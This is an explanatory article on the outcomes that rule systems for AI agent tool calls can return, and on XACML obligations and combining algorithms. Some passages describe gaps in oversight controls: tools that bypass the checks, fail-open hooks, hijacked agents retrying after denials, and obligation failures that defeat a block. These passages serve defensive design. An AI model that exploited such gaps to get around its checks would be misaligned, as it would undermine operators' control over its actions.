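# Decision outcomes beyond allow and deny in rule languages for AI agents

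## What a rule can make happen when it fires

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, querying a database or sending email. Organisations that run agents write rules for these actions. A rule pairs a condition, such as "the recipient is outside the company", with an outcome that must follow when the condition holds. Access-control systems, which determine who may open which file or record, have traditionally offered two outcomes, allow and deny. Rule languages for agents can also require a person to approve the action first, or have the software change or postpone the action, mask its result, or end the agent's work.

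### How a call reaches a tool

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop that turns that text into action. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description of its arguments. To use one, the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. The application's code (or, for some tools, the model provider's server) runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then either requests another tool or finishes.

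The example throughout is a call to `send_email(to, body)`. An agent has summarized the quarter's sales and requests `send_email` with an outside consultant's address in `to` and the summary in `body`. The summary happens to include a customer's phone number.

Because the model doesn't run the tool itself, other code can step in between the request and its effect. The enforcement point intercepts the call, and the decision point evaluates the rules and returns an outcome for the enforcement point to carry out. Both names appear in OASIS's access-control standard, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) applies this split to tool calls. Its enforcement point sends the decision point the tool's name, the arguments, the budget and some context, such as earlier calls. The decision point returns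 an outcome, the reasons for it and a hint on how to fix the call.

A decision point can return "ask" even if it has no way to reach a person, so the enforcement point needs one. An enforcement point also governs only the calls that pass through it. OpenAI's *Guardrails* documents an agent toolkit whose tool checks cover functions the developer defined, but not hosted tools or the built-in shell tool, so a rule on `send_email` doesn't stop an agent that can send mail from the shell.

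A rule written into the model's instructions can guide the model, but it can't enforce anything. When Microsoft introduced its Agent Control Specification, it pointed out that such an instruction sits in the same stream of text as user input, tool results and possibly an attacker's words.

### The outcomes, applied to one email

If the rule returns *allow*, the email goes to the consultant as the agent wrote it, including the phone number. If it returns *log* or *warn*, the email still goes out, but the system makes a record or raises a caution. Microsoft includes *warn* among its four decisions. Sigdel and Baral log every decision, so logging isn't a separate outcome in their design.

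*Deny* stops the email and gives the model a refusal where it expected a delivery receipt. The agent keeps running.

*Ask* holds the email until a person approves or rejects it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus offer only those two choices, while the agent framework LangChain also lets the person edit the arguments. An approver using LangChain could delete the phone number and send the rest.

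Under *rewrite*, the machine does that editing. It strips the phone number, or swaps the consultant's address for an internal one, and sends the changed email without asking anyone. The main difficulty is knowing whether the changed call still does what the user wanted. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries a finite set of edits and keeps one only if it preserves the user's intent and the policy permits the result. If an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more, the search can propose 40 instead, provided the task allows a smaller amount. The search found a permissible edit for 88 of 252 recorded denials caused by bad argument values, so about two thirds were still refused.

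*Redact* masks parts of a tool's output before the model receives it. For example, if the mail server's receipt lists hidden recipients, the enforcement point masks them. Sigdel and Baral's sample policy masks any output that looks like a cloud access key or a private key.

*Halt* stops the email and ends the agent's whole run.

*Defer* suspends the email so that another process can decide on it later, but sources use the term differently. *Faramesh* (2026) has only permit, defer and deny, and its defer covers every kind of waiting, including waiting for human approval. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, separates deferral from approval and reserves it for calls whose context is too incomplete or contradictory to judge. Errico's example is an agent that starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window. For the email, deferral in this sense might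 mean waiting for a directory lookup to establish who the consultant is. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* uses "defer" for a call that awaits approval, and adds "retry" as another outcome.

Since the names are unreliable, it's safer to sort outcomes by their effects.

| Outcome | Does the email go out? | As the agent wrote it? | Who must act next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow, log, warn | Yes | Yes | The machine, which runs the tool |
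| Rewrite | Yes | No | The machine, which edits the call and runs it |
| Redact | It already has | Yes, but the model sees an altered result | The model |
| Ask | Only if a person approves | Yes, unless the approver can edit it | A person |
| Defer | Not yet | Depends on how the matter is settled | Another process, or a person |
| Deny | No | – | The model |
| Halt | No, if the rule fires before the call | – | The calling program, or a person |

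### Blocking one call or halting the run

Deny and halt both block a tool call, but halt also ends the run. OpenAI's toolkit gives a tool check three possible results. `allow` lets the call proceed. `rejectContent` skips the call, sends the model a message, such as an instruction to remove secrets first, and lets the run continue. `throwException` raises an error and stops execution. In OpenAI's guardrails library, a single setting controls whether to reject the call or halt the run, and the default is to reject the call and continue.

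Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the best case for blocking. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a second model, the classifier, approves or blocks its tool calls in the user's place. When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives a refusal as the tool's result, with an instruction to find a safer path. On 10,000 real calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if the errors are independent, a run of 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false block. A system that halted on every block would needlessly stop more than half of such runs, whereas in auto mode each false block leads to one retry.

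One objection to letting an agent retry after a denial is that a hijacked agent can retry too. Anthropic limits this by stopping the model and asking a person after three denials in a row or twenty in total. If there is no interface for reaching a person, the system terminates the process. The outcome can therefore change from deny to ask or halt during a run.

### Before the call and after it

Sigdel and Baral give the order of operations as an algorithm. The decision point evaluates the call and the system logs the decision. A denial returns an error at once, and a call that needs approval waits for it. The enforcement point then applies any changes to the arguments and runs the tool. Finally, it redacts the output, logs what happened and returns the result. Microsoft's specification likewise has separate interception points before and after a tool call, out of eight in total.

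A rule can protect the customer's phone number in this email only by acting before the tool runs. Afterwards the consultant has the message, and masking the receipt changes only what the model reads. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code also warns that by the time a tool's result is replaced, any files written, commands executed and network requests sent have already taken effect. The unmasked text may also survive elsewhere, since Claude Code's telemetry captures the original output before it is replaced. OpenAI's `rejectContent` is easy to misread because it skips the call if a check returns it beforehand, but only replaces the output if a check returns it afterwards.

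Redaction is more useful one call before the email, when the agent reads the customer database. If a rule had masked the phone number then, the model would have had no number to put in the email.

### When the rule itself fails

A rule may fail to produce a decision because the script that checks recipients crashes, the decision point times out, or the approver is unavailable. A system fails closed if it blocks the call in such cases, and fails open if it lets the call through.

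Claude Code mostly fails open by default. Its users attach rules as hooks, small programs that run at set moments, and when a hook crashes or times out, the call continues through the normal permission checks. A mistyped path is enough to keep a rule from ever running. To block the call when a hook fails, users must set the hook's `onFailure` field to "block". If a script that checks emails then crashes, it stops every email, including emails the rule would have allowed.

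An error inside a condition can cause a subtler failure. For example, a rule might allow the email if the recipient is *not* on a blocklist. If the blocklist fails to load, a careless evaluator finds no match, treats "on the blocklist" as false, and allows the email. Sankar and colleagues guard against this by distinguishing "false" from "error". Their system admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error.

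When a rule asks for approval, failing closed means treating no response as a denial. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking an action if its review times out. Claude Code similarly denies a call when the session cannot show a permission prompt, unless a hook has decided otherwise.

### Why two values used to be enough

An XACML rule has one of two effects, Permit or Deny, though a policy author can attach obligations (duties) and advice (suggestions) to the decision. This was probably enough because a human could handle whatever followed a refusal, so the rule language didn't need to express it. A clerk who can't open a file reads the error message and phones the administrator. When a conventional program is refused access, it throws an error and its developer investigates.

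People who build systems for agents often justify the extra outcomes by pointing out that an action's risk depends on context. Microsoft gives the example of a credential for the chat service Slack, which is harmless for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Errico makes a similar point about an agent that reads customer data and then sends an email, where each action is permitted alone but the combination is a leak. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) follows a support agent's email through authorization and notes that no policy author could have listed that exact action in advance.

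These points are all true, but most of them are reasons to write richer conditions. A rule can take the agent's whole history into account and still end in allow or deny, as Sankar and colleagues' rules do. The system in *Five Primitives* also returns only permit or deny. Context is a reason to add another outcome only when the rule's author can't write a condition that separates good emails from bad ones, but someone who sees the particular email could tell which it is.

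An agent reads a refusal and tries again, so the wording of the refusal affects what it does next. Sankar and colleagues tested this with five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks. Some agents learned only that a call had not run, while others also received the violated rule and a hint. Agents given the rule and hint repeated blocked calls less often, and recovered actions rose from 34 to 48. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest, from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per condition, so the results for individual models may be partly noise.

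A rule may also return "ask" when no user is there to answer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, for example, describes unattended jobs that compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and Jira. If nobody answers, the system can treat the silence as a denial or end the run. It can also save the run's state and resume once someone decides, which OpenAI's toolkit supports. Deferral is useful mainly for this last case.

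A rule language with more than two outcomes needs an exact meaning for each one, since "defer" alone can mean several things. It also needs a way to choose when rules conflict, as when one rule allows an email, another sends it to a person and a third strips the phone number. Someone also has to bear the burden of the extra outcomes. In Sigdel and Baral's replayed workflows, adding approvals and redaction to a policy that already checked arguments and budgets raised the share of unsafe actions blocked from 59.7% to 68.1%, but cut task success from 13.3% to 6.7%. Those tests used simulated tools and no live approvers, so they don't measure the time and attention that approvals require.

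## XACML: obligations and advice attached to a decision

XACML, first standardized in 2003, has rules that can only permit or deny. Anything more, such as a notification or a log entry, is attached to the decision as an obligation or as advice. This design lets the language express many outcomes without adding more possible decisions. The language must also specify what happens when the decision is clear but the attached duty fails, which XACML's designers and users argued about for a decade.

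### The four decisions

An XACML policy contains rules, and a policy set contains policies. If a rule's condition is true, the rule returns its effect, Permit or Deny. If the condition is false, the rule returns NotApplicable, and if an error prevents evaluation, it returns Indeterminate. A combining algorithm turns the rules' results into one decision.

That decision takes one of the same four values. Permit grants the request and Deny refuses it. NotApplicable means that the decision point has no policy that applies to the request, as when the only policy on file concerns medical records and the request is to send an email. Indeterminate means that the decision point could not evaluate the request. OASIS lists missing attributes, network errors and division by zero among the possible reasons. NotApplicable and Indeterminate describe how the evaluation went rather than what the policy author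 wanted.

When the decision point returns Indeterminate, it can add the status code `missing-attribute` and name the attributes it lacks. The enforcement point may then look them up and submit the request again. The decision point must not ask for an attribute that the request already supplied, so the exchange eventually ends. This is close to deferral in Errico's narrow sense, where a call waits for missing context. In XACML, however, the enforcement point has to hold the call and submit a new request.

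### Writing an obligation

A rule, a policy or a policy set can contain obligation expressions. Each has an identifier, a `FulfillOn` field set to Permit or Deny, and any number of arguments. An advice expression has the same parts under slightly different names. An enforcement point must act on an obligation but may ignore advice. Both are addressed to the enforcement point, which is ordinary software, whereas some newer policy languages assign duties to the agent's model.

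Suppose a company lets its agent email outside consultants as long as the enforcement point enters each recipient in a disclosure register. The author could attach this expression to the rule that permits the email:

```xml
<ObligationExpression
    ObligationId="urn:example:record-disclosure"
    FulfillOn="Permit">
  <AttributeAssignmentExpression AttributeId="urn:example:recipient">
    <AttributeDesignator
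        Category="urn:example:tool-call"
        AttributeId="urn:example:to"
        DataType="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:data-type:rfc822Name"
        MustBePresent="true"/>
  </AttributeAssignmentExpression>
</ObligationExpression>
```

The innermost element looks up the call's `to` argument. Because `MustBePresent` is true, a missing recipient causes an error that makes the whole rule Indeterminate instead of Permit. If it were false, the obligation would be returned without a recipient.

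A worked example in the standard includes both a required and an optional attribute. A physician may write to a patient's medical record provided that the patient receives an email about it. The patient's email address is required, so the policy evaluates to Indeterminate if the record has none. The physician's identifier, which completes the sentence "Your medical record has been accessed by:", is optional. If it is missing, the sentence ends at the colon.

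### One request from start to finish

With that rule in place, the email to the consultant passes through five steps.

1. The agent requests `send_email`. The enforcement point intercepts the call and passes it to a context handler, a component that translates it into XACML's standard form.
2. The decision point finds the policies that apply and evaluates their rules. If a condition depends on something outside the request, such as whether the consultant has signed a confidentiality agreement, the context handler fetches it from a directory or database.
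3. The condition holds, so the rule returns Permit. This matches `FulfillOn`, so the decision point evaluates the obligation expression and puts the real address in place of the lookup. (If several policies apply, the way they combine determines which obligations survive.)
4. The decision point returns the response below.
5. The enforcement point finds its code for `record-disclosure`, writes the address to the register and sends the email.

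```xml
<Result>
  <Decision>Permit</Decision>
  <Obligations>
    <Obligation ObligationId="urn:example:record-disclosure">
      <AttributeAssignment
          AttributeId="urn:example:recipient"
          DataType="urn:oasis:names:tc:xacml:1.0:data-type:rfc822Name"
      >consultant@example.org</AttributeAssignment>
    </Obligation>
  </Obligations>
</Result>
```

The enforcement point receives only the obligation's identifier and some values, so its own code must already contain everything else about the obligation. Identifiers must match character for character. If the policy's author had typed `Record-Disclosure`, the enforcement point would not recognize the obligation.

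In the standard's data-flow model, which is explanatory, the enforcement point fulfils obligations before it grants access. The binding text requires only that the enforcement point "can and will discharge" its obligations, so some can be fulfilled after the call.

### When the enforcement point can't comply

If the register is offline, or the enforcement point has no code for the obligation, what happens next depends on which of three kinds of enforcement point the company runs.

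A *base* enforcement point permits access on Permit and denies it on Deny, but only if it understands the attached obligations and can and will carry them out. OASIS leaves its behaviour on NotApplicable and Indeterminate undefined. A *deny-biased* enforcement point permits access only on a Permit whose obligations it can carry out, and otherwise denies it. A *permit-biased* enforcement point denies access only on a Deny whose obligations it can carry out, and otherwise permits it.

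In *Obligations* (2009), a comment to the committee, Dent worked out what this means when an obligation fails. The first two result columns below are his, and the last follows from the standard's text.

| Enforcement point | Permit, obligation fails | Deny, obligation fails | NotApplicable or Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Denies | Permits | Undefined |
| Deny-biased | Denies | Denies | Denies |
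| Permit-biased | Permits | Permits | Permits |

The middle column shows a serious problem. For example, a rule might deny emails to addresses on a blocklist and oblige the enforcement point to alert the security team. If the alert system is down, a permit-biased enforcement point sends the email to the blocklisted address. A base enforcement point does the same if its programmer took the words "only if" literally. An attacker who could disable the alerts could also get past the block, so an obligation meant to strengthen the denial makes it easier to defeat.

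Users had noticed the problem years earlier. In *Base and Permit-biased PEPs* (2004), a thread on the developers' mailing list, Mary Kolencik asked whether a Deny with an impossible obligation becomes a permit under version 2.0, which had the same wording as version 3.0. A list member who signed himself Seth told her to forget she had read that part of the specification. He thought an enforcement point that can't discharge an obligation can't keep its contract with the decision point, and that in most systems it should deny. A second reply confirmed that a permit-biased enforcement point lets the request through even if the obligations are nonsensical.

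Of the three biases, only deny-biased always blocks an agent's tool call when something fails, but this means a failed obligation can block a harmless call. Dent asked why there was no "response biased" enforcement point, which would follow the decision whether or not it could discharge the obligations. Attaching a duty as advice has roughly that effect for that duty. If the policy author attaches the security alert as advice, the blocklisted email stays blocked under any of the three biases, even when the alert fails.

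### What a failed obligation does to the decision

In May 2012 Andrea Margheri, a master's student in Florence, was writing a formal semantics for XACML 3.0 and got stuck on the base enforcement point. In an exchange with Lockhart, *XACML 3.0 Obligations* (2012), he asked whether a Permit becomes Deny or Indeterminate if the enforcement point can't understand the obligations.

Hal Lockhart of Oracle, one of the committee's chairs, answered that the decision remains Permit with obligations, but the enforcement point acts as if it had been Deny. The decision point is finished once it has responded, and it cannot detect that the obligation failed. If the disclosure register is down, the decision point's log therefore contains a Permit for an email that nobody received, so anyone auditing the agent also needs the enforcement point's log.

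Lockhart's answer is consistent, but it didn't satisfy Nick Duan, who replied in the same thread with a notification duty like the one in the medical example. If the mail server is down, the enforcement point must refuse access, even though the notification isn't essential. Duan suggested that the committee consider removing obligations and advice from the standard, since they dealt with business logic rather than access control.

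Lockhart offered two ways to handle a mail server outage. The first is to define the obligation less strictly. "Send an email" could require a signed acknowledgement from the recipient, or only that the message has joined a queue, which can usually accept messages while the server is down. The second is to use advice, which the committee had added in version 3.0 for actions that are desirable but not required.

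He also quoted a sentence from the specification requiring conforming enforcement points to deny access unless they can discharge every obligation. In the published standard, that sentence is in a non-binding background section, while the binding section defines the permit-biased enforcement point, which does the opposite. A company that relied on the quoted sentence could badly overestimate how safe its deployment is.

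### Log, redact and ask as obligations

Logging fits the obligation mechanism best of the outcomes that agent rule languages offer. The disclosure register is an example. An author who wants to log refusals too must write a second expression, because `FulfillOn` takes only one value. XACML can't attach obligations to NotApplicable or Indeterminate decisions, so the enforcement point needs its own code to log those requests, which investigators often want to see.

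Redaction is harder because the enforcement point has to accept the obligation before the query runs and can fulfil it only afterwards. For example, when the agent reads the customer database, a rule might return Permit with an obligation to mask phone numbers in the result. Lockhart discussed the same difficulty with a duty he called extremely common, destroying data after a set number of days. He wrote that nobody can know that a future event will occur, only that every present step towards it is complete. If the masking crashes, the query has already run and a late denial can't undo it. The enforcement point could still withhold the entire result from the model, but only if the parties wrote that fallback into the obligation's definition. They would also have to agree on the order in which obligations are carried out, because if one requires masking and another requires logging, the standard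 doesn't settle whether the log gets the phone number.

A policy can encode *ask* by attaching an obligation such as `ask-approval` to a Permit. The enforcement point then holds the email and contacts a person. If the person agrees, the obligation is fulfilled and the enforcement point sends the email. If the person refuses, the obligation fails, and a base or deny-biased enforcement point blocks the email. A permit-biased one that follows its rule strictly would send it despite the refusal. The decision point records a Permit in every case, although the approver made the real decision. Duan had complained that nothing stops people from defining an obligation that does the actual permitting or denying, as `ask-approval` does.

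XACML's missing-attribute mechanism probably offers a better encoding. A rule permits the email only if the request contains an `approved-by` attribute, which the rule marks as required. The first request lacks this attribute, so unless another rule determines the decision, the decision point returns Indeterminate and can name the missing attribute. The enforcement point then asks a person to approve the email, adds the approver's name to the request and resubmits it. OASIS explicitly allows even a deny-biased enforcement point to resubmit in this way.

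The approval is now an input to the decision, so the decision point can check whether the approver has the authority to approve. It could also require two approvers, as OASIS envisages for high-value financial transactions. The main weakness is that the enforcement point needs special code for this loop, and the decision point may withhold the attribute's name for security reasons. If the code is missing or the name is withheld, a deny-biased enforcement point blocks the email.

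### What an analysis of decisions misses

Replacing `record-disclosure` with `ask-approval` in the example changes one string in the policy. The decision is still Permit, but a person now sees the email before it goes out.

OASIS standardizes the structure of an obligation but leaves its meaning to the parties. XACML 3.0 defines no standard obligation actions, so policy writers and those who run the enforcement point need what OASIS calls a "bilateral agreement". If a company moves its policies to a different vendor's enforcement point without a new agreement, the best outcome is that unknown obligations block the calls. A worse possibility is that the new vendor uses the same identifier for something else.

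The missing meanings also limit automated analysis. Suppose a security team wants to prove that no agent can email an outsider without approval. A tool that examines only decisions finds a Permit for the consultant and reports a violation, even if every such Permit carries `ask-approval`. The same tool would find no difference between two versions of a policy that return identical decisions for every request, even if one of them dropped the approval step.

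Lockhart accepted this criticism. He wrote that, for analysis, it is best to keep all the policy logic in the XACML policies rather than spread it into the semantics of obligations. Another reply to Margheri called obligations a hook for returning "any functional effect" and advised him to leave them out of his formal model because the thesis already involved so much work.

Some of the information survives because the identifiers are still in the policy. A company with a fixed list of obligations could build an analyzer that treats `ask-approval` as a separate outcome, but its private list wouldn't help analyze anyone else's policies. One OASIS profile provides some standardization for a single purpose, defining an obligation-based method for separation of duties.

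Lockhart defended the gap by arguing that it is a mistake to write detailed standards around poorly understood technology. That was a fair argument in 2012, and it still seems to have some force, since agent systems now define "defer" in different ways. But the gap means that each deployment has to supply the meanings itself.

### The proposal for a fifth decision

The committee had considered a different design before it published version 1.0. In October 2002, Daniel argued in *7.7 Obligations*, a message to the committee's list, that an obligation is a decision of its own. He counted five evaluation outcomes, the fifth being "permit with obligation", and wanted the combining algorithms to take it into account. Under his proposal, the standard would require any system implementing obligations to recognize the fifth outcome, but would not prescribe what to do with it.

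He was joining a dispute between two other members. Polar Humenn thought the standard should govern only the decision point, because an enforcement point is just a place in somebody's application and nobody could sensibly test it for conformity. Bill Parducci replied that there is little hope of reproducible access control if the standard assumes nothing about how applications use the results. As a fallback, Humenn suggested giving the decision point a list of the obligations that the enforcement point understands, either in its configuration or with each request. The decision point would then answer Deny whenever a Permit would carry an obligation not on the list.

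Each proposal would have solved part of the problem. With Daniel's fifth decision, an analysis could distinguish an unconditional Permit from a conditional one, and a combining algorithm could rank them. But *ask* and *log* would both be "permit with obligation", so the analysis still couldn't distinguish them. Humenn's scheme would have answered Margheri's question about obligations that the enforcement point can't understand, because the decision itself would be Deny. But the register could still go offline a second after the decision, so Permits with failed obligations would still occur.

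XACML 3.0 includes neither idea. According to Lockhart, the standard required little of enforcement points before version 2.0, which introduced the duty to enforce obligations and the notion of bias.

### XACML 4.0 and its Notice element

OASIS's September 2024 draft of XACML 4.0 merges obligations and advice into a single element, `Notice`, with an `IsObligation` attribute that distinguishes them. To make the disclosure register a suggestion instead of a requirement, the policy author would change that attribute rather than rewrite the expression as advice.

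The committee has since moved the core model into a specification that doesn't depend on XML, OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026). XACML is now the name of the model's XML form, defined in OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026), and the committee planned JSON and YAML forms as well. According to OASIS's *Minutes for 17 February 2026 TC Meeting* (2026), the committee's three voting members unanimously approved the XACML 4.0 draft and its JSON companions for a 30-day public review. XACML 4.0 is still at that first committee draft, dated 18 February 2026, so version 3.0 remains the approved standard.

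ACAL keeps the notice as the common form of obligations and advice, and keeps the same four decisions. It still defines no standard obligation actions and leaves their meaning to bilateral agreement. An analyzer can therefore determine from an ACAL policy that a notice is compulsory, but not whether it requires holding the email for a person or adding a line to a log.

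## XACML: which obligations survive when policies are combined

Suppose two rules permit the agent's email to the consultant. One carries the obligation `record-disclosure` and the other `ask-approval`. The enforcement point may receive both obligations or only one, depending on how the decision point combines the rules. If it receives only `record-disclosure`, nobody reviews the email.

### How three algorithms reach a decision

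Every XACML policy names a combining algorithm. Under *deny-overrides*, the result is Deny if any rule denies. If none does, the result is Permit as long as at least one rule permits and no rule that could have denied failed with an error. *Permit-overrides* works the same way with Permit and Deny swapped. *First-applicable* evaluates the rules in the order listed and returns the result of the first one that permits or denies. If a rule fails with an error before then, evaluation ends with Indeterminate. The same algorithms combine policies into a policy set.

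The OASIS standard labels each error with the decision the broken rule might have returned. A Deny rule whose condition causes an error returns Indeterminate{D}, and a Permit rule returns Indeterminate{P}. Under deny-overrides, another rule's Permit still stands alongside an Indeterminate{P}, because the broken rule could not have returned Deny. This is sound for the decision, but it doesn't account for any obligation attached to the broken rule.

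### What happens to the obligations

A rule's obligation reaches the enforcement point only if the decision point evaluated the rule and the results of the rule and each enclosing policy all match the final decision.

The first test matters because the algorithms stop early. In OASIS's binding pseudocode, deny-overrides returns at the first Deny because no later result could change the decision. Any obligations on the remaining rules are lost.

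| Algorithm | Evaluation stops at | Obligations returned with Permit | Obligations returned with Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | The first Deny | Those of every permitting rule | Those of the first denying rule reached |
| Permit-overrides | The first Permit | Those of the first permitting rule reached | Those of every denying rule |
| First-applicable | The first Permit, Deny or error | Those of the deciding rule | Those of the deciding rule |

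An author can also attach an obligation to the policy itself. It then accompanies any matching result of that policy, whichever rule produced it.

### The four-rule example

A 2011 message to the XACML committee, *New Issue*, used a small example to show the consequences. A deny-overrides policy has two Deny rules, R1d and R2d, and two Permit rules, R3p and R4p. Each has its own obligation, O1d to O4p. The message leaves the rules abstract, but for the email they might be these:

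| Rule | Condition | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| R1d | The recipient is on a blocklist | O1d: alert the security team |
| R2d | The body contains a customer's phone number | O2d: tell the privacy officer |
| R3p | The agent works for the sales team | O3p: record the disclosure |
| R4p | The recipient is a contracted consultant | O4p: ask for approval |

Suppose all four conditions hold. If the decision point takes the rules in the order listed, R1d denies and evaluation stops. The enforcement point receives Deny with O1d, so the security team gets an alert and the privacy officer doesn't. If the decision point starts with R2d, the reverse happens. If it starts with R3p, it notes the Permit and continues until it reaches one of the Deny rules. It then discards O3p, because a Permit obligation doesn't match a Deny. All 24 possible orders return Deny, but half return it with O1d and the other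 half with O2d.

If the recipient isn't on the blocklist and the body contains no phone number, neither Deny rule applies, so the decision point must check all four rules before it can permit the email. It returns Permit with both O3p and O4p. As described in the message, ten permitting rules can yield ten sets of obligations, while ten denying rules yield only one.

The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, which depends only on whether any rule denies. The obligations, however, depend on which denying rule is processed first, and OASIS allows the decision point to process the rules in any order. The standard warns that the resulting set of obligations is "not deterministic". Two conforming products could therefore notify different people about the same email.

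Where this is unacceptable, OASIS recommends an algorithm such as *ordered-deny-overrides*, which evaluates the rules in the order listed. The example then always returns O1d, but never O2d. Swapping the first two rules still changes who gets the alert without changing any decision.

### Why not return every obligation?

In *Multiple obligations* (2011), Erik Rissanen of the software company Axiomatics gave a counterexample to having the decision point return the obligations of every rule whose condition holds. In his example, anyone with printing enabled may print and receives an invoice, but a second rule denies printing to people who logged in with only basic authentication. A separate policy lets staff print for free, however they logged in, provided that the system records the print job.

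Alice is a staff member who used basic authentication. In the first policy, the Deny overrides the Permit, so the invoice obligation is dropped. The staff policy permits her to print and adds the logging obligation. An ordered permit-overrides set combines the two policies and returns Permit with only the logging obligation, as intended. If it had returned every obligation, Alice would also have been billed.

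Remon Sinnema of EMC replied that combining algorithms resolve conflicts by picking a winning rule rather than by combining decisions, since nobody can both permit and deny a request. He said it would therefore make sense to return only the winning rule's obligations. Rissanen thought this was probably the most meaningful view in most cases, but he wanted each algorithm to define how it handles obligations because under majority voting, for example, several rules cause the decision together.

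His example also has a problem, though. If Alice logs in with stronger authentication, the first policy permits her to print and evaluation stops there. She gets an invoice because the staff policy that would have spared her one never runs. Choosing a single rule works well when rules disagree, but the choice can be arbitrary when several agree.

### The 2013 dispute

In March 2013, in the thread *Issues Relating to Obligations*, Lockhart recalled an old argument about skipped policies in which he had been "firmly in the optimized evaluation camp". He asked whether a suitable choice of algorithm could force the decision point to evaluate everything. Rissanen said it could. He suggested deny-overrides, which keeps going after a Permit, to collect all the permit obligations, and permit-overrides to collect all the deny obligations.

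Mohammad Jafari, a security architect at Edmond Scientific, called this "tricking" the decision point. He wanted policy authors to be able to choose separately how decisions combine and how obligations combine. In his example, Alice and Bob have separated, and Alice wants a new psychologist, Doris, to read the notes from their couples counselling. Consent from either client is enough, so the policies should be combined with permit-overrides. But Bob's consent obliges the system to redact his name and address. If the decision point reaches Alice's consent first, it stops before reaching Bob's, and Doris sees his address.

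A member named David defended that result in the same thread. He argued that if different people write the rules and one rule permits access without obligations, permit-overrides makes that permission sufficient. He said anyone who wants every obligation carried out needs a different algorithm, "permit overrides but all obligations have to be effected".

David and Jafari were closer than they sounded, because Jafari's short-term proposal was a set of new algorithms that took account of obligations. They disagreed about what permit-overrides already means. David read Alice's permission as a complete grant, while Jafari thought it settled the decision but left the obligations open. Jafari was right that permit-overrides doesn't specify *whose* permit prevails. If the decision point reaches Bob's rule first, the redaction applies, so the standard doesn't reliably implement David's reading either.

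However, the counselling policy would be odd under any algorithm. If Bob never consents, his obligation never arises and Doris can read his address on Alice's consent alone, so he gets more privacy by consenting than by staying silent. Attaching the redaction to the enclosing policy would be safer.

### Does the workaround hold up?

If both clients consent, deny-overrides works as Rissanen promised. The decision point evaluates both rules and returns the redaction. But if Bob refuses and his rule returns Deny, Doris gets nothing, even though Alice's consent was supposed to be enough.

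The policy author can avoid this by making Bob's refusal NotApplicable instead of Deny. This works for policies made up entirely of Permit rules, because deny-overrides and permit-overrides always reach the same decision when no rule can deny, and only deny-overrides collects all the permit obligations.

For other policies, an author can nest one algorithm inside another. Jafari worked out such a design in May 2013, in a thread about a rival proposal by Steven Legg of ViewDS, *XACML v3.0 Obligation and Advice Authority (OAA) Profile Version 1.0 uploaded* (2013). In outline, it looks like this:

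```text
Outer set (deny-overrides)
    Access set (deny-unless-permit)
        Permit Alice to read documents
        Permit Bob to create, read, update and destroy documents
    Duty policy (deny-overrides)
        Permit create, update and destroy    -> obligation: log
        Permit any action on a sensitive one -> obligation: get approval
```

The access set decides whether a request is allowed, and the rules in the duty policy only carry obligations. The access set's algorithm, *deny-unless-permit*, turns anything other than a Permit into a Deny. If Bob updates a sensitive document, both parts permit it, and the enforcement point receives both obligations. If Alice tries to update one, the access set denies it and overrides the duty policy. Without deny-unless-permit, the access set would return NotApplicable for a request that none of its rules covered, and a duty rule's Permit would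 allow the request.

Legg found several faults in the design. It can't carry obligations on a Deny. It also turns every NotApplicable or Indeterminate into a Deny, which suits only a deny-biased enforcement point. The conversion hides missing-attribute errors too, so it would break the `approved-by` method of asking for approval. Legg had tried many variations to support deny obligations as well. The best of them, on which he commented "Ouch!", turned NotApplicable and Indeterminate into denials with obligations attached.

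The way deny-overrides handles errors causes a worse fault. Suppose the approval rule needs to look up whether a document is sensitive, and the lookup fails. The rule returns Indeterminate{P}. The logging rule and the access set still permit Bob's update, so deny-overrides returns Permit with only the logging obligation, and Bob's change goes through without approval. A deny-biased enforcement point wouldn't help, because it receives an ordinary Permit with an obligation it can carry out.

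### The Obligation and Advice Authority

Legg (2013) wanted to compute obligations entirely separately from the access decision. Legg's example is an alert that should go out whenever somebody updates a particular resource. If one rule lets a group both query and update the resource, an alert attached to that rule also goes out for every query. The policy writer would have to split the rule in two just to limit the alert to updates.

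Legg's solution was a second decision point called the Obligation and Advice Authority, which he had already implemented at ViewDS. It works in four steps.

1. The context handler sends the request to the ordinary decision point and receives a decision.
2. It adds that decision to the original request as a new attribute and sends the enlarged request to the Authority.
3. The Authority evaluates its own policies. A typical rule has the effect Permit, a condition such as "the action is an update", a target that specifies which decisions it applies to, and the obligation to return.
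4. If the Authority returns Permit, the context handler adds its obligations to the original decision. If it returns Indeterminate, the overall result becomes Indeterminate. If it returns Deny or NotApplicable, the original response goes out unchanged.

The Authority combines its rules with deny-overrides, and because they all permit, it evaluates every one. The ordinary decision point can still use permit-overrides and stop early, which gives Jafari the separation he asked for. In the counselling case, the access policy would need only one client's consent, and a rule in the Authority would require the redaction.

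The Authority can also attach obligations to NotApplicable and Indeterminate decisions, which XACML otherwise doesn't allow. Rissanen found this contradictory because, if no policy applied, it was unclear where the obligation came from. Legg answered that some obligations don't depend on the decision, such as an alert about any attempt to open a protected file.

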